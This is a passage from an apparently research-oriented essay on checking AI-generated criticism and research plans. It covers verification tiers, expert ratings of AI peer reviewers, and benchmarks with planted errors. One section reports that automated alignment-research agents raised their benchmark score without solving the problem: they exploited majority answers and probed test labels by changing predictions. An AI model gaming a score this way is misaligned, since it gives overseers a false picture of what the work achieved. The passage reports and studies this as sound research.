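A task splits well if people can check its parts separately and combine their verdicts into a verdict on the whole. The researcher could ask a statistician about the number of schools, a reading specialist about the test, and someone who has run school trials about dropouts. Each would have less to check than the researcher and would know more about it.

The parts may still not fit together. Suppose the statistician approves forty schools and the trial manager suggests leaving out any school that quits. If six schools quit, the trial is less likely to detect a gain with the remaining thirty-four, and the two groups may no longer be comparable. Neither adviser made a mistake in their own part, so somebody has to check how the two parts work together.

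Reviewers also need to see the parts of the work they are checking. Ding and colleagues describe a study of a coding agent in which people gave feedback on its output without seeing its code. The agent never completed a full task this way, because the same visible fault could have many causes. Feedback began to work once it also drew on the code.

Splitting up the work of checking an output doesn't remove that work. In Liang's simplified model, the time a person needs to check an output grows in proportion to its size, so a plan twice as long takes twice as long to check. The exception is work that a machine can check, such as code with a good set of tests.

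### Whether people agree on a standard

A task has an agreed standard if people who know the subject would accept the same answers as good. There is no such standard for deciding whether printed books are the right comparison for the app. A head teacher deciding what to buy might want to know whether the app beats books, while a psychologist studying how children learn might prefer to compare it with ordinary lessons.

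People can sometimes create a standard in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a set of test cases for a programming problem. The researcher could decide before the trial how large a gain would justify buying the app. This would stop her from adjusting the standard to suit the result, though it wouldn't tell her whether the trial was well designed.

### A research task with a benchmark

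Anthropic's automated alignment researchers show how far a prepared standard can take a research task. These are AI agents that propose methods, test them and share their findings. In the first study, Wen and colleagues asked them to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, and scored each method by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

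*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure, and that most alignment problems are not so neat. The measure is how much of the gap between a weak teacher and a strong student a method recovers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 80% when trained on correct labels, and a new method brings the student to 75%, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of work on existing methods. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

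The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it. Agents could also change the prediction for one test question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the right label. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught. But even one of the best legitimate methods improved the result by only half a point when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and that gain could have been chance.

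Anthropic's later study of ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, used a tougher standard. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks for each failure, and their score was the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its average would be 40%. Anthropic also kept one benchmark hidden, and the top method beat the untrained model there too on all ten failures. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods outscored them on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and each agent score was the best of about 150.

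The benchmarks leave out a good deal:

- **Behaviour in real use.** The scores stand in for how a model will behave after release, and the study didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.
- **Side effects.** The researchers checked for damage only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 points or more in five cases, and every method passed.
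- **Failures that nobody has measured.** The agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, perhaps because it is new or rare. Failures that appear only after days of work are also hard to study with half-hour training runs.

Someone also has to decide whether a benchmark measures the right thing. The researchers read about 25 test items and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. Making this difficult judgment once per benchmark instead of once per method saves a lot of work when there are 1,601 methods, but a wrong judgment affects all of them.

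### Whether a missed error can be put right

A missed error does less harm if someone later notices it in time to undo it. Feng and Liu (2026) observe in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* that a faulty software prototype wastes an afternoon, while a flawed research claim can mislead a whole field.

Bowkis and colleagues credit much of scientific progress to later work that exposes earlier mistakes. They think this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. It may fail altogether in AI safety, because the first sign of a mistaken assessment could be a dangerous system already in use.

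Even within one experiment, only some mistakes can be fixed later. A researcher who forgets to plot the results for boys and girls separately can do it a year later, but if she forgets to test the pupils' reading before the term starts, she can never get those scores. She should therefore take the most care in checking the choices she can't redo, even if other mistakes are more likely.

### The eight tiers of checks

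Ding and colleagues' ladder, which ranks checks by how much a pass proves and how hard it is to cheat, has eight tiers.

| Tier | Who or what passes the output | Where it is common | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A proof-checking program | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement matches the intended claim |
| II | Executable tests | Coding | How the program behaves on other inputs |
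| III | A physical experiment or a simulator | Robotic laboratories | Why the result occurred, and whether it holds elsewhere |
| IV | A cited source | Literature reviews | Whether the source supports the conclusion |
| V | A trained scoring model or another indirect measure | Automated research loops | Whether the score tracks quality |
| VI | A human expert | People working with AI | Errors that the expert misses |
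| VII | Other agents, or system logs | Teams of agents | Whether the agents share a mistake |
| VIII | A language model's own judgment | AI graders | The model's biases, such as favouring long answers or its own |

An automatic test ranks above an expert because a system can mislead the expert with a persuasive argument, which wouldn't affect the test's result. Some models that predict protein structures also output a confidence score for each part of the structure. Ding and colleagues rank this score near the bottom, even though it is automatic, because it is the model's estimate of its own reliability and can be high when the prediction is wrong.

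They find that most AI research agents depend on the lower tiers, while the strongest checks are found in fields such as theorem proving. A single plan can span several tiers. Simulating the forty-school trial tests the sample size (tier III), checking the earlier trial shows whether it really found no effect (tier IV), and a specialist can judge the choice of printed books (tier VI). No tier covers the claim that the plan has no other fatal flaw. The ladder leaves out the time and money a check takes, which often decide which checks people carry out.

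### When a list of criticisms is worth reading

Suppose an AI system gives the researcher 20 criticisms, and she needs ten minutes to check each one. That is a realistic figure, since Kim and colleagues' experts took 469 hours to rate 2,960 criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes each. Suppose also that finding a real flaw now saves her 40 minutes later. Whether the list is worth her time then depends on its precision, the share of criticisms that are real flaws:

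| | Precision of 85% | Precision of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 17 | 4 |
| Time saved | 680 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Time spent checking | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Net result | 480 minutes gained | 40 minutes lost |

For *N* criticisms with precision *p*, a benefit *b* for each real flaw and a checking cost *c* for each criticism, the net benefit is

*N*(*pb* − *c*),

which is zero when *p* = *c* ÷ *b*. Here the break-even precision is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The length of the list doesn't affect it, so a longer list of the same quality only increases the gain or the loss.

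The benefit of catching a real flaw matters as much as the list's precision. If catching one saves the researcher ten hours, the list is worth checking at any precision above 1.7%. If every real flaw is a typing error and catching one saves her five minutes, the list isn't worth checking even if every criticism is correct.

She will also make mistakes. Suppose she recognises 90% of the real flaws but also accepts 20% of the false criticisms, each of which costs her an hour of needless work. The net benefit per criticism is then

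0.9 × 40*p* − 0.2 × 60(1 − *p*) − 10 = 48*p* − 22 minutes,

and the break-even precision rises from 25% to 46%. Criticisms that sound convincing when they are false can therefore make a list worthless even if nearly half of it is right.

The researcher can roughly estimate the precision by checking five randomly chosen criticisms. If all five are false, the list can't have 85% precision, because at that precision only three of its 20 criticisms would be false.

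The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, faced this problem with reports of security flaws, many of them written with AI. ITPro (2026) reported that they received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs but none a security vulnerability, and checking them "took a good while". The project stopped paying rewards for reports, partly to reduce the number of AI-generated ones. A bad report mostly takes up the time of the people who check it, so senders have little reason to hold it back.

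### Predictions

If these features matter as much as they seem to, the evidence on AI critiques and experiment designs should show the following:

1. Experts agree more about whether a criticism is correct than about how important it is, even after allowing for chance. They can often look up what makes a criticism correct, while its importance depends on what the research is for.
2. AI reviewers have higher precision than recall. A reviewer can leave out criticisms it can't support, but high recall requires it to find every flaw.
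3. AI help makes people better at catching errors when it points to a specific flaw. It does much less to help them recognise that a piece of work is sound.
4. Graders agree more closely when they use a detailed rubric than when they give an overall opinion of a plan. Their grades still say little about whether the plan would work, because a rubric covers only the flaws that its writers thought of.
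5. Experts are much worse at predicting which experiment designs will succeed than at finding faults in them. If their rankings closely matched the results once someone ran the experiments, the difference between local and global claims would matter less in practice than it does in logic.
6. People report the most benefit from AI in tasks where they can run or look up the answer quickly. Frequent reports of large benefits from conceptual criticism, confirmed by what happened later, would count against this.

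## Expert ratings of individual AI criticisms

The most direct way to find out how many of an AI system's criticisms are right is to have specialists check each one. Kim and colleagues did this for 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which took 45 scientists 469 hours. Earlier evaluations had mostly compared the scores or recommendations of AI and human reviewers. But two reviewers can recommend rejection for different reasons, so a matching recommendation is weak evidence that either of them was right.

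### How the scientists rated the criticisms

The researchers chose papers that had public human reviews and a draft posted before review, so the AI reviewers could judge an early version too. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each worked as an agent that could open the figures, supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, except the sites that held the published papers and their reviews. Each could make at most five criticisms and was instructed to raise only significant problems.

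The AI and human criticisms look quite different. The AI criticism about nearly singular matrices, in the paper on simulating the motion of molecules, included quotations from the paper, its code and a software manual. A human reviewer of the same paper wrote only two sentences, saying that one figure should include a comparison with Car–Parrinello molecular dynamics, a common simulation technique, and that the text should at least mention it to be less misleading. The reviewer quoted nothing, so a rater must already know whether specialists would expect that comparison.

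A scientist from the paper's subfield rated each criticism in three steps, first for correctness, then for significance, then for evidence. Raters had to answer "not correct" if they had even slight doubt. A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, had the highest level of significance and came with enough evidence. After rating the criticisms of a paper, the scientist also picked the paper's best and worst human reviews.

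### AI reviewers made more mistakes and fewer minor points

These are averages across papers:

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

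All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined test, GPT-5.2 scored 11.6 percentage points higher than the best human on the papers where both could be compared (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3). The other two AI reviewers did not differ significantly from the best human.

The limit of five criticisms favors the AI reviewers in these percentages. Human reviewers list typing errors and small requests along with their main objections, which lowers their average, while the AI reviewers had to choose their strongest points. In total, criticisms by top-rated humans passed all three tests more often, 544 times against 259 for GPT-5.2 (some criticisms had two raters and count twice). An author would therefore get more useful points from the best human review, but would have fewer useless ones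 to read with GPT-5.2.

The comparison also has an opposing bias, which favors the human reviewer. The scientists chose the best human reviewer after rating everyone's criticisms, so they were more likely to choose someone they had happened to rate generously. They did not select the AI reviewers this way.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a similar figure for correctness. The researchers built a tool on GPT-5 that looks for mistakes in published AI papers, then checked 316 mistakes it had reported in 60 papers and judged 83.2% of them to be real. However, they were assessing their own tool, and the figure doesn't measure how much each mistake mattered.

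### Sixteen weaknesses

The scientists could also comment on what they rated. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' failings into 16 kinds:

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Does not know what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Too harsh, or asks for something unrealistic or outside the paper's scope | 46 |
| Says something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeats the other AI reviewers | 28 |
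| Vague, wordy or without a clear request | 24 |
| Trivial | 16 |
| Misunderstands a technical term | 13 |
| Cites evidence that appeared after the draft | 9 |
| Exaggerates small mismatches between code and text | 9 |
| Criticises a limitation the authors had already admitted | 6 |
| Misreads a figure or caption | 6 |
| Misquotes the paper or invents a quotation | 5 |
| Misses supplementary material | 3 |
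| Ignores earlier work that the authors cite | 2 |
| Misreads a table | 1 |
| Cannot analyse figures | 1 |

The top three weaknesses account for over half of the comments, and the researchers single them out as the most important. In an example of the most common weakness, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper did not publish the settings others would need to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who rated it agreed that the settings were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep this material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. In an example of an unrealistic demand, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of brain disorders relied on gene-activity data from healthy brains. That was accurate, but the rater thought the authors could do nothing about it.

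Only the third weakness in the table necessarily makes a criticism false. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper explains the correction and gives its equation. Kim and colleagues blame the agents' limited memory. When an agent has read more than it can hold, it summarises the earlier material and loses details.

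Experts who judge severity by what is normal in their field may be applying too low a standard. One scientist played down an AI reviewer's concerns about statistics on the grounds that machine-learning researchers no longer "care so much about statistical rigor", but the AI reviewer may have been right to ask for more. If a whole field tolerates a weak method, its members will rate a sound objection to it as excessive.

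The counts cover only comments about AI reviewers, so they don't show how often human reviewers have the same failings. The scientists also praised the AI reviewers in 132 comments, most often for catching statistical problems (45) and reading the code (28). One scientist admitted they seldom check code because it takes too long. One AI reviewer was the only reviewer to notice that an abstract said a device had no protective layer, while a figure caption mentioned one.

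### How much reviewers overlap

A second reviewer is most useful when they find problems the first did not. Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. They used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms, after it agreed with people's judgments on 92.7% of 164 test pairs. They then corrected the results for its error rate.

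About 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in any human review of the paper. Experts rated 82% of these as correct, close to the 84% for AI criticisms that a human had also made, so most were real problems that the human reviewers had missed or left out. Among the correct criticisms, 58% of the unmatched ones were rated at the highest level of significance, compared with 64% of the matched ones.

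The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more than the human reviewers' did. When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, about 21% of the pairs matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. The human figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0% to 7.7%, and none of the test pairs contained two human criticisms.

This sevenfold difference also exaggerates the contrast, because the share of matching pairs depends on how many criticisms each reviewer makes. Suppose two AI reviewers make four criticisms each and have three in common. Three of their 16 pairs match, or 19%. If two human reviewers make eight criticisms each and have two in common, two of their 64 pairs match, or 3%. The AI reviewers share 75% of their criticisms and the humans 25%, a threefold difference.

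A simpler count is how many criticisms nobody else on a panel of three made. The researchers' figures work out at 45% for three humans and 24% for three AI reviewers. They also counted the criticisms per paper that were unmatched within the panel and passed all three tests:

| Panel | Useful criticisms that no other member made |
|---|---|
| Three humans | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI reviewer | 3.9 |
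| One human and two AI reviewers | 3.5 |
| Three AI reviewers | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with an AI reviewer therefore did not reduce the number of useful distinct criticisms, but replacing all three reduced it by more than half. Some of that reduction comes from the limit of five criticisms per AI review. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of the paper that a human reviewer commented on, but they made only 46% of the same criticisms.

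Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, also found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. They converted reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when AI agents wrote them and 0.81 when the conference's human reviewers did. This is weaker evidence of shared criticisms, because similar wording also raises the score.

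The same thing seems to be happening in real peer review. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to extract the criticisms from reviews and match them within each paper. It measured overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, and the number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.1 to 5.5. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper.

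AI use may not explain the whole rise, since overlap between unflagged reviews also grew, from 10.8% to 14.5%. That growth may be partly due to AI use the detector missed. The detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews after a model had only polished their language, so a flag doesn't show that an AI chose the criticisms.

Running several AI systems on one paper can catch more errors than running one. Litvak (2026) found in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that the best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93.

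### How far to trust the raters

All these results depend on the scientists' verdicts. The 908 criticisms with two raters came from 27 papers. The raters agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. The calculation below uses these published figures to work out how often they agreed that a criticism was *wrong*, which Kim and colleagues do not report.

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

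(0.858 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.803

If both raters reject the same share *r* of criticisms, then

*r*² + (1 − *r*)² = 0.803,

so *r* is about 0.11, and each rater rejects about 11% of criticisms. They disagree on 14.2%, which means that each rejects 7.1% alone, and they both reject the remaining 4%. So when one expert calls a criticism wrong, the other agrees only about 4 ÷ 11, or 36%, of the time.

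When one expert rejected a criticism, the other usually thought it was correct. Both experts accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split over 129. That makes 201 rejections (2 × 36 + 129), and the other expert agreed with 72 of them, or 36%. If the experts had picked their rejections at random, the figure would have been 11%, so their standards overlap somewhat.

The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1 to kappa when most verdicts are the same. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of "correct" verdicts. Here π is 0.89, so chance agreement is about 0.20, compared with 0.80 under kappa, and AC1 is 0.82, which is "almost perfect" by a common convention. However, two raters who each rejected 11% of the criticisms at random would still get an AC1 of about 0.75, so a high AC1 is little evidence that experts can tell which criticisms are wrong.

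The experts agreed better about AI criticisms, with a kappa of 0.47 against 0.12 for human ones. The same calculation gives these approximate figures:

| | AI criticisms (340) | Human criticisms (568) |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts reject | 7% | 2% |
| At least one expert rejects | 20% | 17% |
| If one rejects, the other agrees | 54% | 20% |

One likely reason is that the AI reviewers had to state their main point separately and quote their evidence, so both raters had the same thing to check. In the table, the AI reviewers' precision is about 93% if a criticism counts as wrong only when both experts reject it, and 80% if one rejection is enough.

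Experts were less consistent about significance. They gave the same significance rating to 59.9% of the 743 criticisms that both accepted, with a kappa of 0.31. The prediction that experts agree more about correctness than significance, even after allowing for chance, held for AI criticisms (kappa was 0.47 for correctness and 0.22 for significance) but not for human criticisms (0.12 and 0.34).

Random disagreement of this kind largely averages out over hundreds of criticisms, so the comparison between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewers is more reliable than the verdict on any single criticism. A bias for or against AI would not average out, and the study could not rule one out. The rating sheets labelled the AI reviewers as AI, and the format of their criticisms would have revealed this anyway. The raters had no training session, and some admitted to gaps in their checking: one had not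 looked at the code behind a criticism about code, and another accepted several criticisms of an analysis while saying that they were not an expert in it. For 55 of the 82 papers, only one scientist rated the criticisms.

### Models as raters

Expert ratings are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Kim and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the experts. They compared each model's verdicts with those of the first expert and used the second expert as a benchmark:

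| Rater | Same verdict on correctness | On significance | On evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |

The models seem about as good as a second expert, but high scores for correctness are easy to get. Since 89% of the experts' verdicts were "correct", a rater who called every criticism correct would agree with them 89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 86.6% agreement across the two experts, which doesn't show that it can spot a bad criticism.

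The models also agreed with one another about significance far more than they agreed with the experts (AC1 of 0.83 to 0.88 between models, and 0.43 to 0.55 between models and experts). They seem to share a standard that differs from the experts'. GPT-5.4's most common mistake about correctness was to dismiss a criticism because the paper dealt with part of it. For instance, one reviewer asked for sample sizes to be reported consistently. GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually reported them, while both experts accepted it because the paper didn't always do so.

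The researchers nevertheless used a model as the rater in PeerReview Bench, a benchmark that scores AI reviewers on 78 of the papers. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the model rater passes on all three tests. Recall is the share of the good human criticisms that the AI reviewer also makes. The overall score, F1, combines the two so that a low value of either pulls it down:

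F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| AI reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |

All twelve models in the benchmark had higher precision than recall, as predicted. The limit of five criticisms again explains part of the difference, because the average paper has ten good human criticisms to match. When the researchers raised the limit to fifteen, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 42.3% and its precision did not fall. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.6%, half as high as its predecessor.

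The precision figures are probably too high. Experts passed 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three tests, while the benchmark gives it a precision of 88.9% on nearly the same papers. For Claude Opus 4.5, the expert figure is 53.1% and the benchmark figure is 75.5%, but for Gemini 3.0 Pro they are 50.2% and 53.4%. The model rater is more lenient than the experts, and the gap is much larger for some AI reviewers than for others, which could change their ranking. Kim and colleagues warn that a model may favour reviewers from its own family.

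A different problem with recall is that it counts only flaws that human reviewers raised. If they all missed a serious error, an AI reviewer's recall is the same whether or not it finds that error. The expert ratings also leave out errors that every reviewer missed, because the scientists rated the criticisms they were given and did not search the papers for more.

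## Tests with errors that are known in advance

Researchers need papers with known errors to find out what a reviewer misses. They can plant errors in a paper or collect papers whose errors were found after publication. They then give each paper to a human or AI reviewer and count how many of the known errors the review mentions. They can also count false alarms by having the reviewer assess the unaltered paper.

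*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives simple examples of planted errors. In one paper, the researchers changed a reported speed-up from 2.25-fold to 2.5-fold in one place but left it alone elsewhere. Another paper stated that its training and test data did not overlap, and the researchers changed this to say that the two sets were the same, which would make the test worthless. Other passages in each paper contradicted the change, so a careful reader could catch it without outside knowledge.

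Measuring recall requires a list of flaws, and known errors supply one. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) takes the same approach to databases compiled from scientific papers, whose wrong values are unmarked. Its list was complete only for the errors its researchers injected, and the same limit applies to tests on papers.

### What human reviewers catch

The *BMJ*, a medical journal, used planted errors to test whether training improves its reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, each of the three test papers contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. They found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 major errors, or about 30%. Ten years earlier,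 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues had also tested reviewers at the *BMJ*, using eight planted weaknesses, and the reviewers found about two. Training doesn't seem to help much. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes from ten studies that it may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

These figures count what reviewers wrote down, which may be less than they noticed. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven. Journals also use more than one reviewer. Three reviewers who each had an independent 30% chance of reporting any given error would together report about 66% of errors (1 − 0.7³), though fewer if they tended to notice the same ones.

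### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Recent AI reviewers find more than half of the errors in some tests, but their instructions make a large difference. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints on astrophysics and machine learning, all newer than the models' training data. The errors varied in severity from subtle numerical ones, such as a changed decimal in the abstract, to blatant ones, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. Three language models then decided by majority vote whether each review had identified each error.

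The researchers gave every model two prompts. The short one asked in a single sentence for a referee's report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of planted errors found:

| AI reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
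| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Gemini found over three times as many errors with the long prompt as with the short one. A low score can therefore mean that a model did not look for errors or did not report them, even though it could recognise them. The tools made no difference unless the prompt led the model to use them. On the astrophysics papers, Claude wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check results with the long prompt and none with the short one.

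Misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics. Claude could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, is required to read them. It found 46.7% of these errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical also had the highest overall rate in astrophysics, 70.6%, but GPT-5.5 with shorter instructions came close, at 68.9%.

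Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a test across eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. The best score was similar, at 71.6%, and was achieved by GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, a program that goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. This combination found 85% of the flaws in experiments and their analysis, such as a reversed cause and effect, but only 47% of small changes to equations and numbers. Reviewer3, a commercial tool that makes only a few comments per paper, scored 26.5%.

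Nguyen and colleagues also checked a sample of 40 planted errors by hand. They judged 33 to be real errors, five to be ambiguous and two not to be errors at all. If the sample is typical, a reviewer that found every real error and nothing else would score about 83%, so 71.6% is closer to the maximum than it looks.

These scores are well above the 30% at the *BMJ*, but they don't show that AI reviewers are better than people. The papers and errors were different, and most of the AI tests used errors that a reader can locate in one passage. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls and unsuitable experiments because such flaws rarely have a clear right answer.

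### Errors of omission

The first errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers were too basic to be useful, because the models found them easily. Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without them, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Similarly, the researcher left two schools out of her reading-app study, and nothing in the draft would look wrong to a reviewer.

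Deletions are also harder to score. Many published papers lack the kind of statement that was deleted, so a reviewer who doesn't mention the gap may have noticed it and thought it normal for the field.

### Naming the error

A reviewer can be right that an argument is flawed without knowing where the flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether a model could judge if an answer was correct and whether it could identify the error if there was one. The test used long worked answers to difficult questions, and experts had already checked the reasoning and marked the errors.

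The errors came from several sources, and the table gives the share that the best model and the human experts identified:

| Material | Where the errors came from | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Models' own mistakes | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Graduate-level science questions | Experts wrote flawed solutions | 69.1% | Not tested |
| Questions that apply theorems | Models wrote flawed solutions | 87.4% | Not tested |
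| Surgery questions | Models' answers, marked sentence by sentence | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Questions on Lojban, an invented language | Models' answers, marked sentence by sentence | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | Models' arguments, marked by experts | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The medical comparison makes the models look better relative to humans than they are, because the human score comes from a single clinician, while several clinicians had agreed on the answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher on all the tests.

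Judging an answer and naming its error turned out to be different skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct answers from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. Models and people both did worst on arguments with a correct verdict and faulty reasons. Experts disagreed about many of these arguments, so some of the marked errors may be debatable. A critique can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If an AI system rightly calls the reading-app study unsound but blames the choice of test when the real problem is the analysis, the researcher will fix the wrong part.

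### Faulty reasoning that hardly changed the reviews

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether a flaw affects a review. They took 133 papers on AI and language processing and used a model to break the link between each paper's results and its conclusions. For instance, one paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and its altered copy also claimed a 7% gain that no experiment supported. They made 391 flawed copies and 540 copies with only harmless changes, such as British spelling in place of American. Human checkers judged that about 90% of the edits they examined in the flawed copies made the paper unsound.

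The researchers then compared the automatic reviews of each copy with those of the original on three measures: the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall score. A reviewer that detects faulty reasoning should change its review more for a flawed copy than for a harmless one. None of the automatic reviewers did so to a statistically significant degree on any measure.

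The reviewers may still have noticed some flaws. Their reviews varied considerably even after harmless changes, which could hide one extra criticism. Dycke and Gurevych confirmed that their measures would detect a simulated reviewer that mentioned every flaw and lowered its score, but a reviewer that noticed one flaw in five might have gone undetected.

The models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, are also old. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a more direct test of seven later systems on 115 of the altered papers. It counted how often a review listed the planted error as a weakness. The best system did so for 27% of the papers and the worst for 2%. In some of the failures, the best system had recorded the error in its notes but left it out of the review. All seven used open models, some very small. The strongest models may do much better, since GPT-5.5 found 70% of the reasoning errors that Nguyen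 and colleagues planted, although those errors were different.

### Errors that authors have admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from real errors in research papers. They searched withdrawn papers and PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research, and kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. This left 91 errors in 83 papers. In May 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91.

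Those scores are now out of date. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's tool on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini found 16 of them (55.2%) in one pass. The tool, which splits a paper into sections and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, Gemini by itself accepted a false claim on which the main theorem depended, while the tool constructed a counterexample.

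The real improvement is smaller than the difference between 21.1% and 89.7%. The 21.1% covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, and o3 found none of those. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6% of errors when it had four attempts. Google's grader was also more lenient than SPOT's, because it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The new scores measure only recall, so they don't count any false alarms reported alongside the 26 errors found.

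Models may also have learned about some of these errors from retraction notices. Son and colleagues chose papers from 2024 onwards to avoid this, but newer models are trained on more recent data. A tool that searches the web, as Google's does to check for invented references, might also find a notice. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) notes that planted errors have an advantage here, since no website mentions them.

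Even without this problem, admitted errors are not a fair sample of all errors, because somebody had to notice them first. Recall on unnoticed errors could be lower.

### Papers that don't match their code

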